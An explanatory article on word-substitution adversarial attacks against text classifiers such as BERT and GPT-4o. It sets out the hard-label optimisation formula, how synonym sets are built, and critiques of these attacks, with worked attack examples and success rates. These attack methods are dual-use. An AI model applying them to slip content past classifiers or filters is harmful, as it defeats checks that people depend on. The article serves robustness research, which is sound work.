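# Word-substitution adversarial examples as a constrained optimisation problem: maximising sentence similarity while changing a classifier's prediction

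## Text classifiers and adversarial examples

A text classifier is a program that gives a piece of text one label from a fixed list. A sentiment classifier labels a film review positive or negative, and a news-topic classifier files an article under a heading such as world, sports, business or science. Developers train a classifier on thousands of texts labelled by people, adjusting its internal numbers until its labels mostly agree with theirs. Trained classifiers do well on ordinary text. *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting* (Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi, 2020) reports that BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, was 94.2% accurate on news articles with four topics and 86% accurate on single sentences from film reviews.

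An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a classifier gives it a different label, although a person would see no reason for the change. In *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018) altered a scathing film review that their sentiment classifier had labelled negative with 78.0% confidence. They replaced five words: "terrible" became "horrific" twice and "horrifying" once, "considered" became "regarded", and "kids" became "youngsters". The classifier then labelled the review positive with 59.8% confidence. Maheshwary and colleagues found that changing a single word can be enough, as BERT labelled "Highly watchable stuff" positive and "Exceedingly watchable stuff" negative.

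Spammers could use adversarial texts to get past filters, but researchers mostly build them to test and repair classifiers. *HQA-Attack* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lists improving training data, measuring robustness and developing defences among their uses.

The victim model, f, is the classifier under test, and f(x) is the label it gives to a text x. The original text x is a sequence of n words, w_1 to w_n, and its gold label y is the label recorded for it in the dataset. Attacks start from texts that the victim model labels correctly, so f(x) = y.

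### From pixels to words

Lei, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification*, trace adversarial examples back to 2004 and to emails written to get past spam filters, but the mathematical statement of the problem came from image recognition. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, showed that tiny changes to an image's pixels can make a neural network mislabel it, and they looked for the smallest change that would do so.

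To a computer an image is a list of m numbers between 0 and 1. Write I for the clean image, ρ for the list of amounts to add to those numbers, C for the classifier and ℓ for the wrong label that the attacker wants. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) gives the problem as

minimise ‖ρ‖₂ subject to C(I + ρ) = ℓ and I + ρ ∈ [0, 1]^m.

The double bars denote the length of ρ, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The first condition requires the network to assign the wrong label, and the second keeps the result a valid image. This problem is hard to solve exactly for a deep network, so Szegedy and colleagues approximated the solution with a numerical method that follows the gradient. The gradient gives the rate at which the network's output changes as each pixel gets slightly brighter or darker. *Explaining and Harnessing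 Adversarial Examples* (2014) reports that, on some photograph collections, the human eye could not tell the altered images from the originals.

If nobody can see the change, the correct label is still the same, and a classifier that switches labels must be wrong. Minimising the pixel distance between the original and altered images therefore also guarantees that the picture still shows the same thing.

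Methods for attacking image classifiers don't carry over directly to text, because words are discrete. A pixel can move from 0.50 to 0.51, but no English word lies a hundredth of the way from "good" to "great", and an attacker cannot take a gradient with respect to a word. One workaround is to turn the words into lists of numbers and apply the image method to those. Alzantot and colleagues reject it because it still assumes that a reader will not notice when every word is replaced by a near neighbour. Without some check on syntax, the resulting sentences look odd.

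Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, observe that two different sequences of text can always be told apart, and they ask what could then count as an adversarial example in text. The usual answer is that the changed text must mean the same as the original, which is a much looser standard than looking the same.

An adversarial example should change the classifier's prediction without changing the correct label, which is difficult because one word can reverse a sentence's meaning. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019) warns that an attack defeats its purpose if the correct output changes along with the classifier's. Morris and colleagues found this problem in TextFooler, a published attack that replaces words with supposed synonyms. It turned "a riveting and surprisingly romantic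 ride" into "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". BERT's prediction changed from positive to negative, but most readers would probably also judge the new phrase negative, so the example exposes no error. In their opposite case, changing "film" to "films" in "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" changes BERT's prediction from negative to positive, although the sentence still clearly advises against seeing the film.

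The number of changed words does not show whether a substitution preserves a sentence's meaning. Morris and colleagues also replace "summer's" with "winter's" in Shakespeare's "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" This changes one word, as in the soundtrack sentence, but loses the original meaning. An attacker who wants to stay close to the original therefore needs a measure of similarity in meaning.

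### Word vectors, sentence vectors and cosine similarity

The standard measure of similarity starts from word vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent words. The simplest way to get a word's vector is to count how often it occurs near other words. In *Natural Language Processing*, a set of university course slides, Singh (2024) describes a table with a row and a column for every word. Each cell holds the number of times the row word occurs near the column word, say within four words on either side, and each row is that word's vector. Words used in similar contexts get similar vectors. Current systems learn their vectors by training and use a few hundred numbers per word. A neural text classifier works on such vectors rather than on letters.

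Suppose a table with just two columns counts how often each word occurs near "actor" and "ticket" in a small collection of texts. If "film" occurs 4 times near "actor" and 3 times near "ticket", its vector is (4, 3). In this invented example, "movie" has the vector (8, 6) and "stadium" has (0, 5).

A first measure of likeness is the dot product: multiply the matching entries and add. For "film" and "movie" it is 4 × 8 + 3 × 6 = 50, and for "film" and "stadium" it is 4 × 0 + 3 × 5 = 15. That ordering looks right, but the dot product of "film" with itself is only 25, half its score with "movie", simply because "movie" is the more frequent word. Dividing by the lengths of the two vectors removes this bias and gives the cosine similarity:

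cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖).

The vectors for "film", "movie" and "stadium" have lengths 5, 10 and 5. The cosine is therefore 50 / (5 × 10) = 1, the maximum, for "film" and "movie", and 15 / (5 × 5) = 0.6 for "film" and "stadium". The cosine depends only on the angle between two vectors, drawn as arrows from the origin. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

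A sentence vector represents a whole sentence as a list of numbers, just as a word vector represents a word. Cer, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Sentence Encoder*, released two programs that turn any English string into 512 numbers. The faster one averages the vectors of the words and word pairs and passes the average through a neural network. The more accurate one represents each word in a way that depends on all the other words and their order, then adds up these representations. The cosine formula stays the same, with 512 products in the sum instead of two. Outside this field, *Intelligent Translation Memory Matching and Retrieval with Sentence Encoders* (2020) uses the same method to find sentences that a translator has already translated.

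Sentence similarity, Sim(x, x'), usually means the cosine between the vectors of the original text x and an altered text x'. Maheshwary and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both compute it with the Universal Sentence Encoder. The encoder is itself a neural network and can make errors, and its score is an estimate of how similar a reader would find the two texts.

### What the attacker can see

How an attacker searches for an adversarial example depends on their access to the victim model. With full (white-box) access, the attacker knows the model's architecture and parameters and can compute gradients, which help even for text. HotFlip (2018), which *PivotAttack* (2026) classes as a white-box method, uses gradients to pick which characters to change. With score access, the attacker can only send texts to the model, but receives the probability of every label for each one. With hard-label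 access, the attacker receives only the top label.

Each text sent to the classifier is a query, which costs money. Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026) add in *LBA* that sending many near-identical inputs may expose the attacker. Liu and colleagues argue that the hard-label setting is the realistic one because most commercial services withhold their scores. They offer no survey of services to support this, but they did test their attack on two, from Google and Alibaba.

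The victim classifier labelled the earlier film review "negative" with 78.0% confidence. If the first replacement lowers that figure to 70%, an attacker with score access knows that it helped and keeps it. Alzantot and colleagues automate this with a genetic algorithm. The program maintains a population of altered reviews, ranks them by the probability that the victim gives to the wrong label, and produces the next generation by mixing and further altering texts drawn mostly from the top of the ranking. Lei and colleagues formulate the same aim as maximising the victim's probability for the target label over all ways of replacing at most m words.

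An attacker with hard-label access sees only the predicted label. The classifier may return "negative" after each of the first several word replacements and then "positive" after the next, and nothing in the earlier outputs shows whether the attacker was getting nearer to changing the prediction. Maheshwary and colleagues note that a function that returns only labels is discontinuous, and that small changes to the text usually leave its output unchanged. The attacker therefore has no slope to follow when choosing the next replacement.

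Sentence similarity varies by degrees, and the sentence encoder runs on the attacker's own machine, so the attacker can compare a thousand altered texts with the original without querying the victim classifier. *HQA-Attack* uses this to search for better replacement words. At one step it samples five synonyms for a word, compares the resulting texts by sentence similarity, and uses the comparison to decide in which direction to look for a better replacement. Liu and colleagues count zero queries for that step. The attack queries the classifier only to check whether the label is still wrong.

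Because the label gives only yes or no, the formula makes a changed label a condition that a text must meet and similarity the quantity to maximise. Maheshwary and colleagues also use a genetic algorithm, but theirs favours the texts most similar to the original, whereas the one used by Alzantot and colleagues favoured those that the victim classifier was closest to mislabelling. An attacker with access to the classifier's scores could also maximise similarity, but hard-label access leaves few other goals to pursue.

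### The formula and its dates

In words: take every text that results from replacing words of the original with permitted synonyms, keep those to which the victim gives a different label from the one it gave the original, and choose the text most similar to the original. In symbols:

x* = argmax Sim(x, x') subject to f(x') ≠ f(x).

Here x' ranges over the candidates, which are the texts that can be made from x with the permitted synonyms, and "argmax" means the candidate with the highest Sim rather than the Sim value itself. A candidate for which f(x') ≠ f(x) is an adversarial example in the formal sense, and x* is the one with the highest Sim.

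Suppose the original text has the sentence vector (4, 3) and there are three altered candidates. The first has the vector (3, 4) and a similarity of 0.96, but the victim classifier gives it the same label as the original. The other two have the vectors (5, 0) and (0, 5) and similarities of 0.8 and 0.6, and the classifier gives both a different label. The optimum is the candidate at 0.8, because it is the more similar of the two that change the label. Without the condition on the label, the optimum would be the unaltered text, which has a similarity of 1.

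Maheshwary and colleagues posted their version in December 2020 and published it at the 2021 AAAI conference on artificial intelligence. They maximise a similarity function subject to a criterion that equals 1 when the text lies outside the victim classifier's decision boundary, which separates texts that get the original label from those that get another. They believed they were the first to explore the hard-label setting for language, although they cite a 2017 attack that also relied only on the top label but needed access to training data. Liu and colleagues restated the problem in the notation above for NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, in 2023.

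Researchers still use this formulation, with additions. Guo and colleagues maximise a quality measure that combines similarity with fluency, and they add a constraint on the query budget, the number of times the attacker may query the classifier for a label. They attack models ranging from BERT to GPT-4o.

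## Which texts count as synonym replacements

The formula chooses among the candidates, so the lists of permitted synonyms decide what it can find. Each word w of the original has a synonym set S(w), which contains the words that may replace it and also w itself. A candidate takes one word from the set at each position, so the set of all candidates is the product

Cand(x) = S(w_1) × S(w_2) × … × S(w_n),

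where × stands for every combination of one choice from each set.

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Combinatorial Optimization for Word-level Adversarial Textual Attack*, use the example sentence "I love this movie". The attacker may keep "love" or replace it with "like" or "favor", and may keep "movie" or replace it with "film" or "picture". "I" and "this" have no substitutes, so they stay unchanged. There are therefore 1 × 3 × 1 × 3 = 9 candidates, including the original sentence and "I favor this picture".

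Papers use different notation, but the resulting texts are the same. *Robust Textual Embedding against Word-level Adversarial Attacks* (Yang, Wang and He, 2022) leaves w out of S(w) and adds it back when forming the candidates. *Defense of Word-level Adversarial Attacks via Random Substitution Encoding* (Wang and Wang, 2020) first specifies the words to change and keeps all the others.

Every candidate has n words, because the attacker can only replace a word with one other word in the same position. The attacker cannot insert, delete or reorder words, or replace one word with two, so "motion picture" cannot replace "film". Liu and colleagues list the fixed length as a limitation of HQA-Attack. The original text is also a candidate, because each set contains the original word. It is never an adversarial example, because its label is f(x) and an adversarial example must have a different label.

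The number of candidates is the product of the sizes of the sets. If a text has ten replaceable words with 50 synonyms each, each position has 51 choices, including the original word, so there are 51^10, or about 1.2 × 10^17, candidates. Only 500 of them change a single word and 112,500 change two, while about 82% of all candidates change all ten.

Real texts are often longer than ten words, but not every word is replaceable. Liu and colleagues replace only nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, and Maheshwary and colleagues skip very common words such as "the".

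### How researchers build the synonym sets

Both groups take the 50 words whose vectors are nearest to that of w. Ordinary word vectors would suit this poorly because they place words that appear in similar contexts close together, and these include opposites. In *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints*, Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues (2016) looked up nearest neighbours in GloVe, a widely used collection of word vectors. The closest words to "east" were "west", "north" and "south", and the five closest to "expensive" included "cheaper" and "inexpensive". An attack using these vectors could reverse the meaning of a restaurant review by replacing one word.

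Counter-fitting repairs the vectors after training, with the help of lists of known synonyms and antonyms. It measures the distance between two vectors as d = 1 − cos, and moves the vectors so as to make the sum of three penalties as small as possible:

- for each pair of antonyms, max(0, 1 − d);
- for each pair of synonyms, d;
- for each pair of words that were close neighbours before, any increase in their distance.

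Two antonyms with a cosine similarity of 0.8 have a distance of 0.2 and a penalty of 0.8. The penalty falls to zero once the vectors are at right angles, so counter-fitting makes antonyms look unrelated but does not push them to point in opposite directions. The penalty on neighbours stops the procedure from destroying what the vectors had already captured about other words.

Mrkšić and colleagues counter-fitted vectors for a vocabulary of 76,427 words, using 12,802 antonym pairs and 31,828 synonym pairs. Afterwards, the nearest neighbours of "east" were "eastward", "eastern" and "easterly", and both "cheaper" and "inexpensive" had dropped out of the top five for "expensive". But "afford" had entered that list, and the five words closest to "British" now included "London" and "BBC". These words are related to the target without being its antonyms, so the antonym penalty does not push them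 away. In a separate test on another set of vectors, "groom" and "bride" were still far too similar, as were "dinner" and "breakfast". A word's nearest neighbours depend on its relations to all other words, but *Semantic Specialisation of Distributional Word Vector Spaces using Monolingual and Cross-Lingual Constraints* (2017) notes that counter-fitting pulls and pushes each listed pair without regard to those relations.

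Taking the 50 nearest words also gives every word 50 substitutes, even if it has fewer synonyms. The alternative is to set a maximum distance. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Training with Fast Gradient Projection Method*, allow every word within a straight-line distance of 0.5 in the counter-fitted space, so a word with no close neighbours gets no substitutes. Yang and colleagues use the same distance but keep at most eight words. With eight synonyms for each of ten words, there are 9^10, or about 3.5 billion, candidates, which is about 34 million times fewer than with 50 synonyms each.

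Wang and colleagues also use the original words to fix all the synonym sets before the attack begins. If an attack looked up new synonyms after every replacement, it could move to a synonym of a synonym and drift from the original meaning.

Other attacks find synonyms without vectors. PWWS, a 2019 attack, takes synonyms from WordNet, a database in which lexicographers grouped English words by meaning. Some attacks use sememes, small units of meaning, and treat words with the same sememes as substitutes. The replacements for "love" and "movie" above are of this kind.

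A masked language model such as BERT can also supply the synonym set. The attacker hides one word of the text and uses the model's top predictions for the gap as synonyms. A variant leaves the word visible, which should keep the predictions closer to it. Liu and colleagues tried BERT-based synonyms in HQA-Attack and found them competitive. On AG's News, a collection of news items in four topics, the average sentence similarity was 81.3%, against 82.7% with counter-fitted vectors. But this score compares whole sentences, so a high value does not show that the individual words are synonyms.

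### Synonyms on the list and synonyms in the sentence

Replacements drawn from these lists can change a text's meaning. Liu and colleagues print a news item about Turkey's prospects of joining the European Union. HQA-Attack replaced "european" with "euro" and "enlargement" with "growth", after which BERT classified the item as business instead of world news. The altered text is a valid candidate because both replacements were on the lists. But "euro union" suggests a shared currency and loses the name "European Union". An enlargement commissioner deals with countries that want to join, while a "growth commissioner" sounds like someone in charge of the economy. Both replacements therefore make the text read more like business news.

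In another item, about witnesses against the leader of a Colombian drug cartel, HQA-Attack replaced "kingpin" with "punisher" in one place and "studs" in another. Neither word means the head of a cartel, and "studs" is plural. Because the product treats each position separately, it also permits two different replacements for the same word in one text and cannot treat "European Union" as a unit. In a third item, "children" became the French "enfants".

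A synonym may still not fit the context even if it has the same part of speech as the original word. Maheshwary and colleagues discard synonyms whose part of speech differs, and write that this ensures that the synonym fits the context, but some of their own examples fit poorly. In a question about antivirus software, "computer" became "machinery", which passed the filter because both are nouns. "Ski resorts" became "skating resorts", which are different places. Other replacements in the two papers are much better, such as "fractions" for "portions" and "enthralled" for "enamored".

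Synonym lists are at least better than having none. Maheshwary and colleagues' attack had to change 18.0% of the words in short film reviews when it used random words, compared with 10.7% when it used synonyms.

A more serious problem is that S(w) ignores the sentence, which determines whether two words are synonyms. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (Chiang and Lee, 2022) gives the example "I highly recommend it" from a film review. In WordNet, one sense of "recommend" is to express a good opinion, with the synonym "commend", and another is to push for something, with the synonyms "urge" and "advocate". An attack that merges the two lists can produce "I highly urge it". PWWS merges lists this way. In a news item about the poisoning of a Ukrainian presidential candidate, it changed "around the world" to "around the cosmos". Because "blood" can also mean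 ancestry, it changed a scientist's analysis of the man's blood to an analysis of his "lineage".

Counter-fitted vectors have the same weakness, because each spelling has one vector for all its senses. Chiang and Lee list the 30 nearest words for several words in a headline about a private team setting a date for a space launch. The list for "private" includes "soldier", the list for "sets" includes "gambling", and the list for "team" includes "appliance" and "chore" as well as "squad" and "group".

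A more faithful definition would use a set S(w_i, x) that depends on the whole text as well as on the word. The candidate set would still be a product of these sets. Masked language models provide sets of this form, but they predict words that could fill the gap, and a word can fit without having the same meaning as the original. With "team" hidden in the same headline, BERT's predictions included "rocket", "helicopter" and "charity".

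### Chiang and Lee's count

Chiang and Lee measured how common such replacements are. They used adversarial examples that other researchers had generated from the AG's News test set of about 7,600 items, with a BERT classifier as the victim model. The PWWS attack succeeded on 4,140 of the items and replaced 26,600 words in them.

Chiang and Lee used a program to estimate which WordNet sense each replaced word had in its sentence. They then sorted the replacements into synonyms for that sense, synonyms for another sense, and different forms of the same word, such as a noun made from a verb. Only about 20% of the replacements were synonyms for the estimated sense, while 75% were synonyms for another sense and about 4% were other forms of the word. An appendix gives different figures for the same attack: 16% were synonyms for the estimated sense, 73% were synonyms for another sense, and 7% fit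 none of the categories.

They next listed 30 substitutes from counter-fitted vectors and 30 from BERT for every word that TextFooler had replaced in the same news items. The table gives the average number of each kind in a list of 30.

| Source of the 30 words | Synonym, right sense | Synonym, wrong sense | Antonym | Other form of the word | None of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter-fitted vectors | 0.22 | 1.01 | 0 | 1.55 | 27.22 |
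| BERT, word hidden | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.57 | 28.93 |
| BERT, word visible | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.09 | 1.19 | 27.99 |

Counter-fitting kept antonyms out of its lists, but only about one in five of the words that the attack replaced had a synonym in the right sense among the 30 words listed for it. BERT did worse and sometimes proposed antonyms.

TextFooler draws on the 50 nearest counter-fitted words, as HQA-Attack does, and then applies several filters, but few of the words it selects are synonyms. Of the roughly 49,500 substitutions it made when attacking BERT, 0.8% were synonyms in the right sense, 3.3% were synonyms in a wrong sense, 5% were other forms of the original word, and 91% were none of these. In the item about the space launch, "manned rocket" became "desolate bomb". Chiang and Lee found similar proportions for three other kinds of victim model.

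These figures depend on WordNet, which is a strict standard. A word can be a reasonable replacement without being listed as a synonym, and no human judges checked the large group of replacements that fit none of the categories. Chiang and Lee respond that being a WordNet synonym is a minimum requirement, and most of the words in their sample lists are plainly unrelated. They also regard replacements that are different forms of the same word as mostly ungrammatical, but this group would include harmless changes such as the earlier one from "film" to "films".

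The program that guesses the sense of each word can also make mistakes, and each one could put a good synonym in the wrong-sense column. This matters for PWWS, where that column is large. Correcting these mistakes could hardly improve TextFooler's result, because right and wrong senses together make up only about 4% of its replacements.

Chiang and Lee did not test HQA-Attack or the attack by Maheshwary and colleagues. Both attacks choose replacements by whole-sentence similarity, so their choices may be better than TextFooler's, but they are limited to the same kind of list of candidates.

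### Filters for bad replacements

A common filter requires the cosine similarity between the old and new words' vectors to exceed a threshold. Chiang and Lee tested how well such a threshold separates synonyms in the right sense from each kind of bad replacement. They measured this by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for perfect separation and, by their account, 0.5 for guessing. The threshold scored 0.98 against antonyms and at least 0.90 against random words. The high score for antonyms is expected, because counter-fitting had used WordNet's antonyms to push those pairs apart. The threshold scored only 0.63 against synonyms in the wrong sense and 0.43, worse than guessing, against other forms of the same word. Raising the threshold therefore favours changes such as "recommend" to "recommends" over true synonyms.

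Morris and colleagues tried stricter filters in a revised version of TextFooler. They raised the minimum cosine similarity between words from 0.5 to 0.9, required higher sentence similarity, and added LanguageTool, an open-source grammar checker. The revised attack mostly changed word forms, as in "Chavez Recall Voted" for "Chavez Recall Vote" and "world oil marketed" for "world oil market". LanguageTool should have caught these errors but didn't. To find out why, Chiang and Lee took 1,039 news items in which LanguageTool found no mistakes and changed an average of 4.37 verbs per item to a wrong form. LanguageTool then reported an average of 0.97 errors per item. Filters on whole-sentence similarity also failed to separate good replacements from bad ones.

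Chiang and Lee's simplest proposal for attacks that use WordNet is to identify the original word's sense and accept only synonyms for that sense. They also recommend using sentence encoders that are more sensitive to changes in meaning, and having people inspect the candidate words before researchers rely on them. Filters need to be tested on the odd sentences that attacks produce, because a grammar checker that works on ordinary prose may fail on them.

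Stricter lists would greatly reduce the number of candidates. In "I highly recommend it", the only valid WordNet replacement for "recommend" is "commend". If each of ten replaceable words had one valid alternative, there would be 2^10 = 1,024 candidates instead of 1.2 × 10^17, and an attacker with the 1,000-query limit that Liu and colleagues set could check nearly all of them. Many texts might then have no adversarial example at all. Chiang and Lee accept that real synonym replacements may not fool current classifiers, in which case the earlier evidence of weakness came from bad replacements. That seems too strong as a general conclusion, since BERT changed its label when "highly watchable" became "exceedingly watchable". But a high success rate with loose lists is poor evidence of how often a classifier fails on true synonyms.

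## The condition on the model's label

An attacker may submit only texts that the synonym sets allow, and such a text x' counts as an adversarial example if f(x') ≠ f(x) = y. This condition requires the victim model f to give the original text x its gold label y and to give x' a different label. The label for x' therefore differs from the one in the dataset (f(x') ≠ y).

Liu and colleagues write both claims on one line. Maheshwary and colleagues require only that the label change, and their formula omits the gold label. In *Searching for an Effective Defender*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2021) instead require f(x') ≠ y and a minimum sentence similarity.

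In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses the wrong label t in advance, so the condition is f(x') = t. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs*, give the example of an attacker who wants a classifier to mistake a kitten for a dog. In an untargeted attack, any label other than "kitten" will do. Szegedy and colleagues' pixel problem was targeted, while the word-substitution formula is untargeted.

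### When the versions differ

In this example, a news item has the gold label World and the attacker's target is Business. The table lists some pairs of labels that a victim could give to the original and altered texts, and shows whether each pair meets each condition.

| Original | Altered text | Changed: f(x') ≠ f(x) | Wrong: f(x') ≠ y | Targeted: f(x') = Business |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | Business | yes | yes | yes |
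| World | Sports | yes | yes | no |
| Business | Business | no | yes | yes |
| Business | World | yes | no | no |
| Business | Sports | yes | yes | no |

If the victim labelled the original correctly, any changed label is wrong, so the first two conditions are equivalent. They differ if the victim misclassified the original, for example by labelling a World item as Business. The original then satisfies f(x') ≠ y without any substitution, and because its similarity to itself is 1, the optimum is the unaltered text. The condition f(x') ≠ f(x) rules out the unaltered text but accepts a substitution that changes the victim's label from Business to World, which is correct. If there are only two labels, every substitution this condition accepts for a misclassified item corrects the label.

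Attackers avoid both problems by skipping originals that the victim model misclassifies. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, include this requirement in their definition. Li and colleagues leave it out of theirs, but their results imply it. In one of their experiments, TextFooler reduced BERT's accuracy from 94.5% to 19.1%. This fall of 75.4 points is 79.8% of the texts that BERT had classified correctly, close to the reported success rate of 79.6%. Guo and colleagues assume f(x) = y at the start, so their definition of success, f(x) ≠ f(x'), gives the same result as their algorithm's check that the new label differs from y.

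A targeted attack is at least as hard as an untargeted one. Suppose the most similar candidates labelled Business, Sports and Sci/Tech have similarities of 0.82, 0.74 and 0.61 to a World item. The untargeted optimum is the Business text at 0.82, but an attacker who insists on Sports can reach at most 0.74. With two labels there is only one possible target, so the two problems are the same.

Requiring f(x) = y does not help when the dataset's label y is wrong. Suppose an annotator labelled a favourable film review as negative. If the victim model predicts positive, the attacker skips the review even though the prediction is correct. If the model predicts negative, the attacker proceeds, and a substitution that changes the prediction to positive counts as a success even though the new prediction is correct.

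One of Liu and colleagues' examples may be of this kind. They give the gold label World to a news item that begins "Boys 'cured' with gene therapy". After their attack replaced "children" with "enfants", BERT and two older neural classifiers, WordCNN and WordLSTM, labelled the item Sci/Tech. Many readers would choose Sci/Tech for the original too.

### The missing condition on meaning

A valid adversarial example must also satisfy h(x') = y, where h(x') is the label that competent readers would give the altered text. The formula omits this condition. Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, include it in their definition, which requires the true label to stay the same while the model's label changes. They also note that synonym substitution does not guarantee this, since replacing "race" with "competition" in "the whole race of human kind" changes what the phrase is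 about.

Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sort definitions of adversarial examples by the label with which they compare f(x'):

- prediction change: f(x') ≠ f(x);
- corrupted instance: f(x') ≠ h(x);
- error region: f(x') ≠ h(x').

Only the error-region condition guarantees that the classifier is wrong about the altered text. All three conditions agree if f(x) = h(x) and h(x') = h(x), because f(x), h(x) and h(x') are then the same label. Starting from correctly classified texts ensures that f(x) = h(x), if the gold label is right. Assuming that h(x') = h(x) is safe for images with invisible changes but not for texts with substituted words, so the formula relies on the synonym sets and the similarity score to make it true.

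Researchers leave h(x') out because people have to determine it. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) describes the error-region condition as typically not measurable, since altered inputs usually come without labels. An attack can query a classifier 1,000 times about one text, and it would be impractical to have a panel of readers label that many versions. Liu and colleagues asked ten volunteers to label altered film reviews, but only 50 per attack and dataset, and after the search had finished.

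Sentence similarity cannot fully replace the readers. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) defines an ideal measure as one under which every input is closer to all inputs with the same true label than to any input with a different one. Anyone with such a measure and one labelled example of each class could classify a new text perfectly by giving it the label of the nearest example. Building the measure is therefore as hard as building a perfect classifier.

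### Four possible outcomes

For an original that the victim classified correctly, there are four cases: the substitution changes only the victim's label, only the readers' label, both or neither.

| | Readers still choose y | Readers choose another label |
|---|---|---|
| Victim's label changes | A real error | A correct response to a changed meaning, if the victim's new label matches the readers' |
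| Victim's label stays y | No effect | The victim fails to notice a changed meaning |

Both cases in the upper row satisfy the condition f(x') ≠ f(x) = y, but only a real error is a valid adversarial example. TextFooler's "surprisingly sappy motorbike" satisfied the condition but probably belongs in the upper right cell.

Chen and colleagues give one example in which a BERT model wrongly changed its label and one in which it wrongly kept it. The model classifies pairs of questions as duplicates or non-duplicates. One question was "What's the difference between analog and digital system?" and the other was about the main difference between digital and analog. BERT classified them as duplicates with 92.2% confidence. When "digitized" replaced "digital", it classified them as non-duplicates with 92.3% confidence, although the question had hardly changed. When "sameness" replaced "difference",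 BERT still classified them as duplicates, and its confidence rose to 97.6%.

With three or more labels, a victim model can change its prediction in response to a changed meaning and still be wrong. If substitutions turn a World item into one that readers would label Business, and the victim predicts Sports, the text meets the error-region condition. But it is not a valid adversarial example, because the readers' label changed too.

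Some altered texts may also have no correct label. Tramèr and colleagues allow for this with a "garbage class" for inputs that people would decline to label. If a substitution turns a review into nonsense, the victim model's new label is weak evidence of how well the model handles meaningful reviews.

### Failing to notice a changed meaning

Attacks that maximise similarity subject to a changed model label cannot find cases where the model misses a change in the correct label, because they discard every text whose model label stays the same. In these cases f(x') = f(x) while h(x') ≠ h(x), where f gives the model's label and h the correct one. Tramèr and colleagues call such texts invariance adversarial examples, and Chen and colleagues call them obstinate adversarial examples.

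Tramèr and colleagues looked for changes to MNIST's images of handwritten digits that would alter the digit people saw but not a classifier's prediction. For each image, their automated method found a similar image of another digit, aligned the two and copied over parts of the difference. In one case, changing 20 pixels turned a 3 into a 5, but the classifiers they tested still classified it as a 3. The researchers counted a success only if more than 70% of the people labelling an altered image agreed on a new digit. When no pixel could change by more than 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, the automated method succeeded on 37% of images and manual editing on 88%.

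They then tested a classifier that was mathematically guaranteed to keep its correct label on 87% of test images under any change within the 0.4 limit. It agreed with people on only 60% of the images altered by the automated method and 12% of those altered by hand. The guarantee held, but it also covered altered images that people now read as a different digit, so keeping the original label on those images was wrong.

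Chen and colleagues found a similar trade-off in text. They trained BERT to decide whether one sentence follows from another, using SAFER, a method that randomly replaces words with listed synonyms during training to make the model robust. The success rate of synonym attacks fell from 36% to 11%. But when they replaced one word with its antonym, BERT kept its old label in 63% of cases, up from 56%. RoBERTa, a related model, did so in 67%, also up from 56%.

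Two features of the experiment weaken this evidence. Chen and colleagues assumed that an antonym usually changes the correct label, and did not have people check each sentence. They also took their synonyms from the nearest neighbours in GloVe, which often include antonyms. Some of the training may therefore have taught the models to ignore the same changes that the antonym test introduced.

Chen and colleagues then trained BERT to place a sentence's representation close to those of its synonym versions and far from those of its antonym versions. This lowered the antonym figure to about 35% but raised the success rate of synonym attacks from 11% to about 26%.

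### One victim at a time

The condition depends on the classifier f, so a text is adversarial only for a particular victim model. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with an altered news item about the leader of a Colombian drug cartel. The gold label is World. BERT labelled the altered item Sports and WordLSTM labelled it Business, but WordCNN correctly labelled it World.

Changing the victim model does not change the candidates or their similarity scores, but it changes which candidates meet the condition and therefore which one is optimal. It can also change which original texts an attacker may use, since WordCNN may already misclassify a text that BERT classifies correctly.

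Success rates also depend on the victim model. Guo and colleagues gave several hard-label attacks the same starting procedure and at most 200 queries per Yelp review. The attacks succeeded on 97% of the reviews against BERT and 51% against GPT-4o.

Guo and colleagues also showed GPT-4o the texts with which their own attack had fooled BERT. It gave the gold label to 87% of the altered news items and 66% of the altered short film reviews, so most texts that fooled BERT did not fool GPT-4o. Guo and colleagues take these figures as a sign of how often the original meaning survived. However, GPT-4o's labels are only an approximate substitute for h(x'), because it misclassified about one in ten of the unaltered texts.

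### Victims that sample their answers

The notation f(x) implies that a victim always gives the same label to the same text. But a language model such as GPT-4o usually samples each token of its answer from a probability distribution, so two identical queries can produce different labels.

Suppose a model answers "positive" 90% of the time and "negative" 10% of the time, both for a review and for every altered version of it, so the substitutions have no effect. An attacker who queries 20 altered versions once each still has an 88% chance of receiving at least one "negative", since 1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 0.88. Even the unaltered review could receive a "negative" on a second query, and it would then be the optimum because its similarity to itself is 1.

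The temperature setting controls how random a model's answers are. Guo and colleagues set it to 0.1 for two of the models they attacked, LLaMA 2 and Vicuna, and their algorithm accepts a changed label after a single answer. At a temperature of 0.1, the model raises each probability to the tenth power and rescales the results to add up to 1. If the label is a single token, a 60–40 split between two labels becomes about 98–2, but a 51–49 split becomes only 60–40. Attacks that maximise similarity tend to end near such ties, because they restore original words until the label is about to change back.

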